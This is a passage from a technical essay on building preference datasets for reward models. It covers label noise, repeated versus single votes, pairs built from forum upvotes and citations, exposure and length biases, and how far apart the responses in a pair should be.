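This inflation doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, because multiplying every score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged. In reinforcement learning, larger scores weaken the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point, so the developer would have to strengthen the penalty to match. Cheng and colleagues prove that a developer can't determine the correct scale from majority labels alone without knowing how many people voted or how their votes depend on the gap.

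The theorem also applies to the choice between 12,000 × 1 and 4,000 × 3. If the developer trains on every vote, only the product n × m matters and the two datasets tie. Any cost for making pairs would then favour repeated votes, so the threshold of 1.7 votes applies only to developers who keep just the majority. If they do that, the √m rule gives 4,000 × 3 a variance about 1.7 times as high, close to the ratio from the effective number of labels. (The rule describes large *m*, so at three votes it is only a rough guide.)

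A tie requires the Bradley–Terry model to describe the voters correctly. If their answers follow a different curve, perhaps because some voters are careless on easy pairs, part of the error in the direction stops shrinking as *m* grows when training uses every vote, because the same wrong curve affects all the votes on a pair. Majority labels keep their 1/√m improvement because the majority depends mainly on which response is ahead and much less on the exact vote share. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) uses a different analysis and reaches a compatible conclusion, that combined labels generally beat separate ones once there are enough labellers.

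This robustness is a reason to combine votes that a developer already has. It is a poor reason to buy more of them. With the wrong curve and every vote in use, the variance has the form (b + v/m)/n, where *b* comes from the wrong curve and *v* from random voting. A budget of *B* votes pays for n = B/m pairs, so the variance becomes

(bm + v) / B

and is lowest at one vote per pair. For majority labels it is roughly proportional to √m/B, which also rises with *m*.

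The gap between the two methods depends on how many pairs are close. If most pairs are near coin tosses, training on majority labels uses extra votes almost as efficiently as training on every vote. If close pairs are very rare, extra votes can make the majority-trained model less stable. The labels become so consistent that some set of weights fits them perfectly, and the training loss keeps falling as the weights grow without limit. Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on two real datasets and one partly synthetic one. Models trained on majority labels made more classification errors than those trained on every vote, and their confidence was less accurate.

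### Two experiments that disagree

Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, tested this choice on language tasks other than reward modelling. They used datasets in which several people had labelled each example, so the noise came from real annotators. With a budget of 12,000 annotations, they trained models either on 12,000 examples with one label each or on 4,000 examples labelled by a majority vote of three annotators. In a third version, they labelled 10,000 examples once and trained a model on them. They then spent the remaining 2,000 annotations on two extra votes for each of the 1,000 most suspicious examples, which were those where the model had the largest loss.

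The table shows scores averaged over the models tested, from a simple word-based classifier to a language model with 750 million parameters. The last column shows scores with no budget limit, using the best available label for all 12,000 examples.

| Task | 12,000 once | 4,000 three times | 10,000 once, 1,000 of them rechecked | 12,000 best labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive posts | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 | 82.0 |
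| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 | 59.6 |
| Classifying sentiment | 61.3 | 59.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Finding answers in news articles | 28.6 | 26.9 | 29.2 | 30.1 |

Single labels beat majority labels in all 11 combinations of model and task, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs, but chance alone is unlikely to have favored single labels in all 11. Replacing all the noisy labels with the best available ones added only 0.5 to 1.5 points on average (last column). This helps explain the result, since majority voting could add little by improving the labels and left only a third as many examples to train on.

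Rechecking suspicious examples did slightly better than single labels on every task. When Chen and colleagues instead rechecked 1,000 randomly chosen examples for one of the models, it scored lower than with single labels on all four tasks. The extra votes therefore helped because they went to doubtful labels.

An experiment with handwritten digits points the other way. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, trained an image classifier on 60,000 images with a simulated labeller that gave the wrong digit between 20% and 80% of the time. They counted how many votes the classifier consumed before it first reached each level of accuracy on clean test images. These are the results at 20% noise, in millions of votes:

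| Votes per image | 95% accuracy | 99% accuracy | 99.3% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 28.4 | never |
| 3 | 0.35 | 5.5 | 63.8 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 8.2 | 63.0 |
| Until the votes are clear (3 on average) | 0.45 | 3.5 | 15.0 |

Repeated votes helped little early in training but a lot near the end, and they mattered more as noise rose. At 80% noise, classifiers trained with one or three votes per image never did better than chance, while those trained with 15 reached 99%.

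Three features of the design limit what this implies for preference pairs. The classifier saw the same 60,000 images repeatedly, with fresh votes each time, so the single-vote version had received over 470 votes per image by the time it reached 99%. The experiment therefore tested whether to combine votes before each training step, with no trade-off between extra votes and new images. Bertram and colleagues also multiplied the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, by the number of votes, so the methods differed in more than their labels. Finally, each digit has nine possible wrong labels. At 20% noise, two voters make the same mistake 0.4% of the time on a digit and 4% of the time on a preference pair, so agreement is much stronger evidence of a correct label for a digit than for a pair.

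Their smaller experiment with poker is closer to preference data. A network learned to predict which of two hands was more likely to win, given the first three shared cards. Each label came from dealing the last two cards at random and recording the winner, so the better hand often lost. Each additional deal could either relabel the same pair of hands or label a new pair. Few repetitions per pair gave faster progress at first but lower final accuracy, while too many made training inefficient. This suggests that one label per pair may stop being the best choice once there are enough pairs for a model to approach its peak accuracy.

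The best result in the digits table came from collecting extra votes only where the first ones disagreed. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) likewise stopped collecting votes on an example once the estimated confidence in its label passed a threshold. In simulations with 15,000 labels, this method covered about 50% more examples in one comparison and 23% more in another.

A simple version for preference pairs is to ask two annotators and call a third only if they disagree. The label always matches the majority of three. When *e* is 20%, this takes an average of 2.32 votes per pair, so 12,000 votes cover about 5,170 pairs instead of 4,000. The effective number of pairs is about 3,240, still below the 4,320 for single labels.

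### Labels for a test set

The same choice arises when a developer compares two trained models. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that a developer with a fixed budget of noisy labels can most reliably identify the better of two binary classifiers by collecting a single label for each test example. A reward model acts as a binary classifier when it picks the better response in a pair.

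For example, suppose two reward models disagree on 10% of pairs and one is truly two points more accurate. With an *e* of 20%, single labels shrink the expected difference in measured accuracy to 1.2 points, and on 3,000 pairs its standard error is about 0.6 points. If the developer instead collects three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, majority labels raise the expected difference to 1.6 points, but the standard error rises to 1.0. The chance of choosing the wrong reward model rises from about 2% to 6%.

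Dorner and Hardt's proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of a misleading average falls as a sample grows. The proof concerns which classifier is better, so a developer who wants to know a reward model's true accuracy still needs to estimate *e*.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulations based on seven real datasets and found that collecting as many as 100 responses per item could make a comparison between two models more reproducible than spreading the same budget over more items. This finding differs from the advice above because the paper treats variation among people's responses as part of what the test should measure, whereas the theorem concerns classifiers and labels that are either right or wrong. Testing how well a reward model predicts vote shares is closer to the paper's case, so it requires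 several votes on each test pair.

### When repeated votes are still worth buying

No published experiment appears to have trained reward models on the same number of votes spread over different numbers of pairs. The nearest result is from Kaufmann and colleagues, whose method matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs by using the agreement among four annotators. If ordinary training had needed only one vote per pair, the smaller dataset would have required 2.8 times as many votes (0.7 × 4). Their result shows that agreement is useful information, but not that it justifies the extra votes.

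Researchers could test this directly with MultiPref, which has four votes per pair, two from crowd workers and two from experts in the subject (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). They could train one reward model on a randomly chosen vote from every pair, a second on all four votes from a quarter of the pairs, and a third on the majority labels from that quarter. Comparing the first two models would show whether it helps to spread the same number of votes over more pairs, and comparing the last two would show what is lost by majority voting.

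Until someone runs such a test, a reasonable default for cheap pairs is to label most of them once and a small random sample several times. The repeated labels make it possible to measure the agreement rate, which single labels do not. Suppose a developer with 12,000 votes collects three on each of 400 pairs and one on each of 10,800 others. If *e* is 20%, the effective number of labels falls by only 4%, from 4,320 with one vote per pair to about 4,140. If errors are independent and equally common on all pairs, the developer can use agreement within the sample to estimate *e* with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points.

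The same sample can help identify unreliable annotators if each annotator contributes enough votes. With 40 annotators, the 1,200 repeated votes would come to about 30 each, which is enough to find someone who answers at random but too few to estimate precise weights.

Finding contested pairs takes more votes. Three voters split on 75% of pairs that divide people evenly, but they also split on 27% of pairs where each voter errs 10% of the time. Three votes per pair can therefore help estimate how common disagreement is across a dataset, but they are weak evidence about any single pair. With five votes, only 6% of evenly divided pairs get a unanimous result. A developer who wants a reward model that predicts disagreement needs several votes per pair, even though the same number of votes could have labeled more pairs.

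## Building pairs from upvotes, ratings and citations

A developer who can't afford enough new preference labels can use judgements that people have already made. Forum users upvote answers, readers rate jokes and scientists cite papers, so public data contains far more judgements than a developer could pay annotators to make. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) builds on 2021 work by Askell and colleagues, which found that a reward model trained on forum votes needed fewer human labels afterwards.

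These votes give only a total for each item, however, so the developer first has to turn the totals into pairs.

### From totals to pairs

A typical procedure has five steps:

1. Group items that answer the same prompt, such as replies to one forum question.
2. Correct for exposure, meaning the number of people who had a chance to vote on each item.
3. Drop items with too few votes.
4. Drop pairs whose totals are too close.
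5. In each remaining pair, label the item with the higher total as preferred.

The minimums in steps 3 and 4 protect against chance. If people vote independently, a total of *U* upvotes varies by about √U through luck alone. For two items with equal exposure, the difference between their totals, measured in standard errors, is

z = (U_A − U_B) / √(U_A + U_B)

With 40 upvotes against 20, z is 20/√60, or 2.6. With 12 against 6, z is only 1.4, although the ratio is the same. If both items were equally likely to be better beforehand, the chance that the label names the wrong item is about 0.5% in the first case and 8% in the second. When one total is double the other, the smaller must be at least 12 for the difference to reach two standard errors.

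Many datasets use a minimum percentage difference instead, which is easier to apply but treats small and large totals unevenly. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) built pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories in response to prompts. It required at least 10 upvotes per story and a difference of at least 25% of the winner's total. The closest pair this rule allows is 14 upvotes against 10, a difference of 0.8 standard errors with a 21% chance of a wrong label. It rejects 200 against 160, although that difference is 2.1 standard errors.

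The formula for z gives values that are too high because votes influence one another. Early upvotes can move an answer up the page, where more people see it and vote. If upvotes effectively arrived in groups of four, the standard error would double, and the difference between 40 and 20 upvotes would be only 1.3 standard errors.

An average rating doesn't grow with the size of the audience, but its precision still depends on the number of ratings. In the *New Yorker* caption contest, readers rate captions for a cartoon as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. Suppose these answers count as 3, 2 and 1, with a standard deviation of 0.7. A caption that averages 1.6 is four standard errors ahead of one that averages 1.4 if both have 400 ratings. If the second caption has only 25 ratings, the same lead is only 1.4 standard errors. Captions in this contest normally have unequal numbers of ratings because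 its software collects more for those that are doing well.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, avoided close calls by pairing captions ranked 1 to 10 in a contest with captions ranked 1000 to 1009. A language model fine-tuned on the crowd's rankings from 279 contests chose the higher-ranked caption 82.4% of the time in 100 other contests. Earlier models had managed about 67% without such training. The researchers also built a harder test from captions ranked 30 to 39 and 300 to 309. (How far apart the two examples in a pair should be is a separate question.)

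### Six totals and fifteen pairs

Six answers to one question make 15 possible pairs. Suppose the answers had equal exposure and received 60, 40, 20, 17, 12 and 6 upvotes. The table shows how many pairs remain under different rules. The third column is the average chance of a wrong label, calculated from z. The last column is the effective number of labels, n(1 − 2e)², where n is the number of pairs remaining and e is that average.

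| Rule | Pairs left | Average chance of a wrong label | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any difference | 15 | 4.6% | 12.4 |
| At least 10 upvotes each | 10 | 6.0% | 7.8 |
| At least 10 upvotes each and a 25% difference | 9 | 3.2% | 7.9 |
| At least 2 standard errors | 11 | 0.4% | 10.8 |
| At least 3 standard errors | 7 | under 0.1% | 7.0 |

Dropping the pair with 20 and 17 upvotes is the only filter in this example worth the data it removes, because that pair's label has a 31% chance of being wrong. The other rules remove too much data for the errors they prevent. The minimum of 10 upvotes is especially wasteful because it removes the answer with 6, whose losses to the answers with 60 and 40 are among the clearest results. That minimum is meant to guard against unequal exposure, since an answer with 6 upvotes may have had few readers.

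Minimum vote counts can discard far more data on real sites. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied 42 million comments on four news sites. About half the comments received at least one vote, and 10% received ten or more. A minimum of ten votes would discard 90% of the comments. Both comments in a pair must meet the minimum, so if those that did were spread randomly across pairs, only 1% of pairs would remain.

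The effective numbers in every row of the table are too high because they treat the pairs as independent, when all 15 pairs come from the same six totals. Suppose a popular account links to the worst answer and its upvotes rise from 6 to 70. That answer then wins all five of its pairs, and all five labels are wrong. A rule of two standard errors would remove only its narrow win over the answer with 60 upvotes. The other four wrong labels would pass as reliable, because the rule protects against chance and the link is what inflated this total.

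Using each item in only a few pairs limits the damage from an error in its total. For a given question, Wang and colleagues pick two random answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). LitBench has 43,827 training pairs drawn from 50,309 stories, so each story appears in 1.7 pairs on average. Tong and colleagues use each paper in less than one citation pair on average. Taking fewer pairs per item loses less information than the drop in the number of pairs suggests, because the extra pairs would reuse the same totals.

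Pairs that share items can also inflate test results. If one pair of responses to a prompt is in the training data and another is in the test data, a reward model can score well by memorizing which response was popular. Developers avoid this by putting all responses to the same prompt in either the training data or the test data.

### What a total measures besides quality

The expected number of upvotes is the number of people who see an item multiplied by the share of them who upvote it. If one answer got 40 upvotes from 2,000 viewers and another got 20 from 1,000, both were upvoted by 2% of the people who saw them. Developers could correct for this by dividing upvotes by views, but sites rarely publish view counts, so developers usually compare items that had similar chances of being seen.

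Exposure can matter a great deal to a post's score. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) draws on votes, prizes and editorial decisions collected for 2.8 million texts. One of its datasets contains links posted to Reddit, labelled by whether each link's score was in the top or bottom quarter for its subreddit (a forum within Reddit) that day. The researchers tried to predict the label without using the link's text, from the hour, the weekday, the age of the post, the subreddit, the website and how often the author posts.

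These facts alone gave an AUC of 0.844. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random popular example above a random unpopular one, so guessing gives 0.5. A reward model trained on the raw scores could therefore look accurate while learning mostly about timing and audience, to the extent that these can be inferred from the text.

Authors' reputations affect votes too. Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec asked ten people to judge each of 171 comments as good or bad without seeing who wrote it. The share of upvotes a comment had received on the site explained only 12% of the variation in these judgements. The researchers also trained a simple model to predict the share of upvotes from a comment's words, and its predictions explained 25%.

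That result is encouraging for reward models. A model given only the text can't learn directly that a particular author is popular, and training on many comments averages out much of the luck in individual vote totals. But the sample of 171 comments is small, and three quarters of the variation remained unexplained. The researchers interpret the gap between votes and judgements as a sign that voters respond to authors as well as to text, though some of it may also come from comments with few votes.

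The share of upvotes works poorly at the top of the scale, although dividing upvotes by total votes seems a natural way to cancel exposure. On each of the four news sites, at least a quarter of the comments with ten or more votes had only upvotes, so they tied at 100%. The share is also imprecise when votes are few. On CNN's site, where 82% of votes were upvotes, the share for a typical comment with ten votes would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

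Length is harder to classify. In LitBench's data, the winning story was longer in 65% of pairs before the researchers corrected for length, and popular stories in the r/WritingPrompts data that Spangher and colleagues collected were 1.3 times as long as unpopular ones. Readers may prefer longer stories, or writers who take more care may also write more. Either way, a reward model that learns to reward length will encourage padding. But once the effect of length is removed, the labels record which of two stories readers prefer when length is no longer a clue, and Spangher and colleagues acknowledge that any such correction changes the preference being measured.

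### Matching items before pairing them

The simplest way to equalise exposure is to compare items only within a group that shared the same audience. Replies to the same question at least share that question. Spangher and colleagues compared each news outlet's Twitter posts only with others from the same outlet on the same day, which holds the number of followers and the day's news constant. They grouped Reddit jokes by length, format and topic, labelled the top quarter of each group as popular and the bottom quarter as unpopular, and discarded the middle half. They also averaged the scores of any joke that had been posted several times, which reduces the effect of luck on its score.

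An older post has had longer to collect votes, so LitBench keeps a pair only if the story with more upvotes was posted later. Extra time then can't explain that story's lead. The rule doesn't require an estimate of how quickly votes arrive, but it discards a lot of data. It removes half of all pairs if posting order is unrelated to votes, and more if early stories have an advantage, which is when a correction is needed.

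To remove the length bias, Fein and colleagues sorted the remaining pairs into 100 bins by the difference in length between winner and loser. They then discarded pairs until winners were longer than losers as often as they were shorter, by similar amounts. Because winners were longer in 65% of pairs, this step can keep at most 70% of the data. Always choosing the longer story is then right only half the time, so a reward model gains nothing by doing it.

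Exact matching becomes impractical when many factors matter at once, because few items agree on all of them. For the Reddit links, Spangher and colleagues reduced the factors to a single number, a method known as propensity balancing:

1. Train a model to predict popularity from the unwanted factors alone, such as the hour and the subreddit.
2. Sort the items by the predicted probability and divide them into ten groups.
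3. Within each group, discard items until popular and unpopular ones are equally common.

If a group contained 900 popular links and 100 unpopular ones, the method would keep only 200 of the 1,000. It keeps the most data where the unwanted factors are weak predictors of popularity. In the link dataset, it reduced the AUC for predicting popularity with those factors from 0.844 to 0.508, close to chance, and left 49,112 links.

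Balancing can remove only the effects of factors the developer has measured. An author's post count is a weak proxy for fame, and the researchers had no author records for their r/WritingPrompts stories. Matching papers by field and year, as Tong and colleagues did, does not remove the effect of the authors' prestige on citation counts.

*Judging by the Cover* (2026) addresses a similar problem in tests of truthfulness with a different method. It describes each answer by six surface features and searches for the largest set of pairs on which those features can barely predict the right answer, for example with an AUC of at most 0.53. There are too many sets to try them all, so the search uses a shortcut that scores pairs individually. A developer could apply the same method to pairs built from vote totals. It doesn't require knowing how a bias entered the data, but it can't detect a bias that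 the chosen features don't capture.

### Strict filters or more pairs

Fein and colleagues tested whether their filters were worth the data they removed. They trained a reward model, built on the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, on their own dataset and on two larger ones with looser rules.

| Training pairs | Minimum of 10 upvotes | Winner posted later | Balanced for length | Accuracy on LitBench |
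|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43,827 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest of the three |
| 395,000 | Yes | No | No | Levelled off at 65% |
| 1.03 million | No | Yes | No | Levelled off at 70% |

The strict dataset produced the best reward model, though it had only 4% as many pairs as the largest dataset. This can't easily be explained by chance errors, which should average out over a million pairs. The looser datasets contained biases that all their pairs shared. The model trained on 1.03 million pairs scored the longer story much higher in most cases.

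The comparison is biased towards the strict rules, however, because the test set was built in the same way. A reward model that scores longer responses higher will do badly on a test balanced for length, even if readers do prefer longer responses. The experiment also changed several rules at once, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

The best of the larger reward models, with 8 billion parameters, agreed with 78% of LitBench's labels, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest general-purpose model the researchers tried. They also tested the reward model outside the test set by having it rank 64 AI-written stories for each of 40 prompts. They showed its best and worst choices to 46 crowd workers, whose preferences broadly matched its rankings. The best and worst of 64 stories are easy to compare, so this confirms that the model learned something about quality but doesn't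 show how well it can distinguish stories of similar quality.

Wang and colleagues did the opposite and used as many pairs as they could find. They first compared forums by training a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each and testing it on several benchmarks. The table shows its accuracy on three of these benchmarks. The maths board is part of StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.

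| Source of the votes | Chatbot users' preferences | Correct against incorrect answers | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 57.7% | 69.0% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.4% | 77.0% |
| StackExchange | 62.8% | 62.1% | 84.4% |
| StackExchange, maths board only | 62.9% | 62.0% | 83.3% |

With the number of pairs held equal, the choice of forum changed accuracy on RewardBench by 15 percentage points. StackExchange did best, but the experiment can't isolate the reason because the forums differ in subject, voters and customs. One possible reason is that people can often check whether a technical answer works before they vote on it. More surprisingly, votes on mathematics alone predicted chatbot users' preferences as well as votes from the whole network did.

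The researchers then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models got steadily better at recognising responses that contained planted errors, or that were well written but incomplete or off topic. On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, the larger models improved on more tests than the smaller models did. More data did not clearly improve results on tests of subjective preference.

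Wang and colleagues suggest that the subjective tests reward stylistic features such as length and elaborateness, while their models became more neutral about style during training. If so, the lack of progress is partly due to the tests. Another possible explanation, compatible with the first, is that votes on technical answers contain little information about taste.

Training on the forum votes first was still useful. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on human preference data, scores on many tests were more than 5% higher than with fine-tuning alone. The gains were larger when human data was scarce, and exceeded 10% on some tests. A developer can therefore use millions of inexpensive pairs to teach a model the general features of good answers, and a smaller set of direct comparisons to teach it matters of taste.

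These results are compatible with LitBench's. The tests where more data improved scores mostly measure correctness, which voters on technical answers also seem to reward, whereas LitBench's test penalises the biases that the extra pairs shared.

Citations are a third source of pairs. Tong and colleagues tested the larger of their two main models on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, after the period covered by the training data. It picked the more-cited paper 83.1% of the time, up from 71.7% before training. This measure takes into account whether the model gives the same answer when the two papers swap places. On older papers it scored 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much more capable general model.

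The pairs clearly contain a pattern that carries over to new papers, but the test labels also come from citations, so a model is scored as correct when it reproduces biases in citation counts. Spangher and colleagues found only moderate agreement (a rank correlation of 0.47) between the criteria that predict a paper's citations and those that predict prizes. A reward model trained on citations therefore predicts what researchers will cite, which only partly overlaps with merit.

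### Clues left by the way the data was collected

Even careful matching fails if the winners and losers entered the dataset in different ways. Spangher and colleagues discovered this with captions from the *New Yorker* contest. For each of 227 contests, they collected the three finalists, 20 captions that readers rated highly but the editors passed over, and up to 60 others. The labels here record the editors' choice rather than vote totals, but the same mistake can happen with any kind of label.

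A simple classifier separated finalists from the other captions with an AUC of 0.996, which is implausibly high for a judgement about humour. It had learned to recognise differences in punctuation. The finalists came from the magazine's own website, which uses curly quotation marks, while the other captions came from a research platform and had straight quotation marks or none. After the researchers standardised the quotation marks and dashes, the AUC fell to 0.730. They later found that this fix was incomplete, so 0.730 may still be too high.

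Splitting the data by contest kept any contest from appearing in both the training and test sets, but it did not prevent the leak, because the same clue occurred throughout the data.

Their citation data had a similar fault. For one conference in one year, a classifier separated highly cited papers from rarely cited ones with an AUC of 0.989. The database had no abstracts for most of the rarely cited papers, so their entries had a median length of 73 characters, compared with 1,413 for the highly cited ones. After the researchers downloaded all the records again from a single source, the AUC fell to 0.842, in line with neighbouring years.

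Popularity can also affect the text. People whose Reddit posts succeed often add a note thanking readers for an award, so the researchers deleted such notes from the jokes. Among the unpopular stories, 1,957 were notices that a moderator had removed something. A reward model trained on such text would have learned to favor thank-you notes over moderators' notices, a pattern that holds on Reddit but doesn't help in judging stories.

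Before training the reward model, a developer can check the data with little compute by training a simple classifier to predict the labels from short sequences of characters. If it predicts them much better than anyone could by judging quality, the developer should look at which characters it relies on. Another check is to scramble the word order, because a classifier that still does well can't be relying on how the story unfolds.

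### When the reward model can see the exposure

Scott and Roberts (2026) found in *KARMA* that trying to handle exposure by giving the reward model information about it can backfire. In principle, a model that knows the subreddit and the time of posting could separate their effects from the quality of the text.

One study used about 400,000 Reddit comments from 14,000 communities. To allow for community size, it labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. This avoids comparing a small forum with a large one, but the label is fragile when scores are low. A reply to a comment with 5 points needs only 2 points to count as rewarding, so a single vote can decide the label. A 1-billion-parameter reward model trained to predict the label from the conversation reached 70.8% accuracy. A second version also received the subreddit and the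 date and time, which raised accuracy and related measures by 3–4%.

Scott and Roberts then used each reward model to train other language models with PPO. The table shows the results for Falcon-1B, a small language model. Higher scores are better for humour, and lower scores are better for the other three measures.

| Measure | Before training | Reward from the conversation only | Reward with subreddit and time |
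|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
| Stereotypes | −0.133 | −0.239 | −0.226 |
| Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |

The reward model that predicted votes better produced a worse language model on all four measures, and on three of them the result was also worse than with no training. Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning. Because the reward model could partly predict votes from the subreddit and the hour, it could learn less from the reply, which is the only part that a language model can change.

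The evidence for this is limited. For Pythia-1B, the only other language model they tested this way, the additional data worsened the humour and stereotype scores but improved the toxicity and sycophancy scores. The differences in humour are small for both models. The experiment is still an example of the weak link that Wen and colleagues measured between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy.

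The citation data carries a similar risk, because Tong and colleagues include publication dates in the prompt. Papers matched by year can still differ widely in how long they have had to collect citations. By the end of 2024, a paper from January 2023 would have had 24 months and one from December 2023 only 13. A model given the dates can exploit this difference, and in an example from the paper, the trained model lists publication date first among the factors in its comparison. The two papers in that example appeared only a week apart, so the date could hardly have helped, and it can't help when the same model judges newly proposed research ideas.

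It is safer to use such information to choose the pairs and then withhold it from the reward model. If unwanted factors still influence the trained model after matching, Spangher and colleagues estimate how much of its score those factors can predict and subtract that part.

Neither method changes what voters like. Scott and Roberts also trained six language models on ordinary chat conversations, using the reward model that saw only the conversation. All six scored lower afterwards on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, although none had seen any Reddit data during this training. Their scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so they had probably not just forgotten facts. If Reddit's voters reward a confident falsehood over a dull correction, giving the two comments equal exposure will only make the measure of that preference more accurate.

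## How different the two examples in a pair should be

Zhou and colleagues paired top-ten captions with captions ranked around 1,000th, which makes a wrong label unlikely. But a reward model may already rank such wide pairs correctly. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) lists some extreme cases from *UltraFeedback*. In one, the user asked the chatbot to respond with "OK", and an AI judge gave 10 points to the response that did so and 2 to one that offered help instead. Close pairs contain the finer distinctions that a reward model still has to learn, but people mislabel many of these pairs.

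### How much one label reveals

Suppose a reward model uses a single feature of each response and learns its weight, *w*. If two responses differ by *x* on that feature, the score gap is wx, and the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability p = σ(wx) that the label favours the higher-scoring one. The loss for that label is −log p. Its slope with respect to *w* is −x(1 − p), and its curvature is x²p(1 − p).

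Statisticians call this curvature the Fisher information. The more sharply the loss curves around its minimum, the more precisely the labels determine *w*. The opposite label gives the same curvature, and *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) confirms that this also holds with many features. Since *x* is the gap divided by *w*, and *w* is the same for every pair,

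information per label ∝ gap² × p(1 − p)

As the gap widens, the first factor grows because a larger difference in the feature magnifies the effect of its weight, while the second shrinks because the label becomes more predictable.

| Score gap | People who prefer the better response | Information per label | Information if 10% of answers are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
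| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 0.07 |

A label gives the most information about the weight when the gap is about 2.4. Estimating the weight to within 10% (one standard error) takes about 230 labels at that gap, 350 at a gap of 4 and 1,700 at a gap of 0.5. Any gap between 1.5 and 3.5 gives at least three quarters of the maximum information.

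The last column adds the random slips that Christiano and colleagues assumed. Slips remove about a quarter of the information at a gap of 1 and three quarters at a gap of 4. On a wide pair, a vote for the worse response would otherwise be strong evidence that the weight is smaller than expected, but now it may well be a slip. The best gap falls to about 2.

A developer can't apply the formula directly, because the gaps depend on the scores that the labels are collected to estimate. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) calls a choice of pairs "locally" optimal because it is best only for particular values of the unknown scores. The developer therefore has to estimate the gaps with a preliminary reward model.

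### Close in score, different in content

Close pairs are more valuable for real reward models because these models use many features. The information a pair gives about one feature's weight is the squared difference in that feature times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* depends on the total score gap. Suppose a reward model uses accuracy and fluency, both with a true weight of 1, and fluency's weight is already known. The information about accuracy's weight is then the squared difference in accuracy times *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* depends on the sum of the differences in accuracy and fluency.

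| Accuracy advantage | Fluency advantage | Total gap | Information about the accuracy weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.007 |
| 3 | −3 | 0 | 2.25 |

In the second row, nearly everyone prefers the fluent response, so the label reveals almost nothing about accuracy. In the third row, people split evenly between an accurate response and a fluent one, which shows how much fluency they would give up for accuracy. An even split between two nearly identical responses would reveal nothing.

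The best pairs are therefore close in score but different in content. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies this idea to language models by choosing comparisons that cover a wide range of features but have no obvious winner. One of its criteria, D-optimality, picks the set of pairs that minimises overall uncertainty in the reward model's last-layer weights. Which close pairs are most useful depends on the task. For reasoning, *Reward Learning from Best-of-$N$ Preference Data* gives the example of a correct solution and a plausible near-miss.

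### Four training sets with different levels of agreement

Gooding and Mansoor used human labels to test how the choice of training pairs affects a reward model. They built four training sets of 2,000 pairs each from summary pairs that more than one person had judged. One set had the highest agreement between annotators, one had the lowest, one had a balanced spread of agreement levels, and one was a random sample. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested each model on randomly chosen pairs.

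The model trained on pairs with a spread of agreement levels improved fastest and reached the highest accuracy. The model trained on the pairs with the lowest agreement was clearly the worst, and wrong labels may explain much of that. If people split 60–40 on a typical pair in that set and its label was one person's vote, the 2,000 labels would be about as informative as 80 error-free ones.

Gooding and Mansoor then compared the models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The experts rated coherence (whether the summary is well organised), consistency (whether it matches the facts in the article), fluency and relevance (whether it selects the important content). The table shows rank correlations for each model at its most accurate point in training.

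| Training set | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Spread of agreement | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

The high-agreement model was best at judging consistency, perhaps because annotators agree more readily about factual errors. The model trained on the spread was best on coherence and relevance, which Gooding and Mansoor describe as especially hard to measure. But they acknowledge that the random sample had a similar mix of agreement levels to the spread, and the model trained on it had twice the correlation with consistency. With only one model per training set, some of these differences could be chance. The random sample also had the best average. The experiment therefore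 gives a good reason to avoid training only on the most contested pairs, but little reason to prefer a designed spread to a random sample.

The researchers also used the four reward models to train a small summarisation model. They graded its summaries with ROUGE, which measures how much the wording overlaps with a reference summary. The spread model again did best and the lowest-agreement model did worst, while the high-agreement model brought no improvement on two of the three versions of ROUGE. But ROUGE is a rough measure, and its correlations with the expert ratings ranged from 0.07 to 0.59.

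Gooding and Mansoor suggest generating and labelling the easy pairs automatically, so that annotators can spend their time on harder ones.

### Wide pairs or narrow pairs

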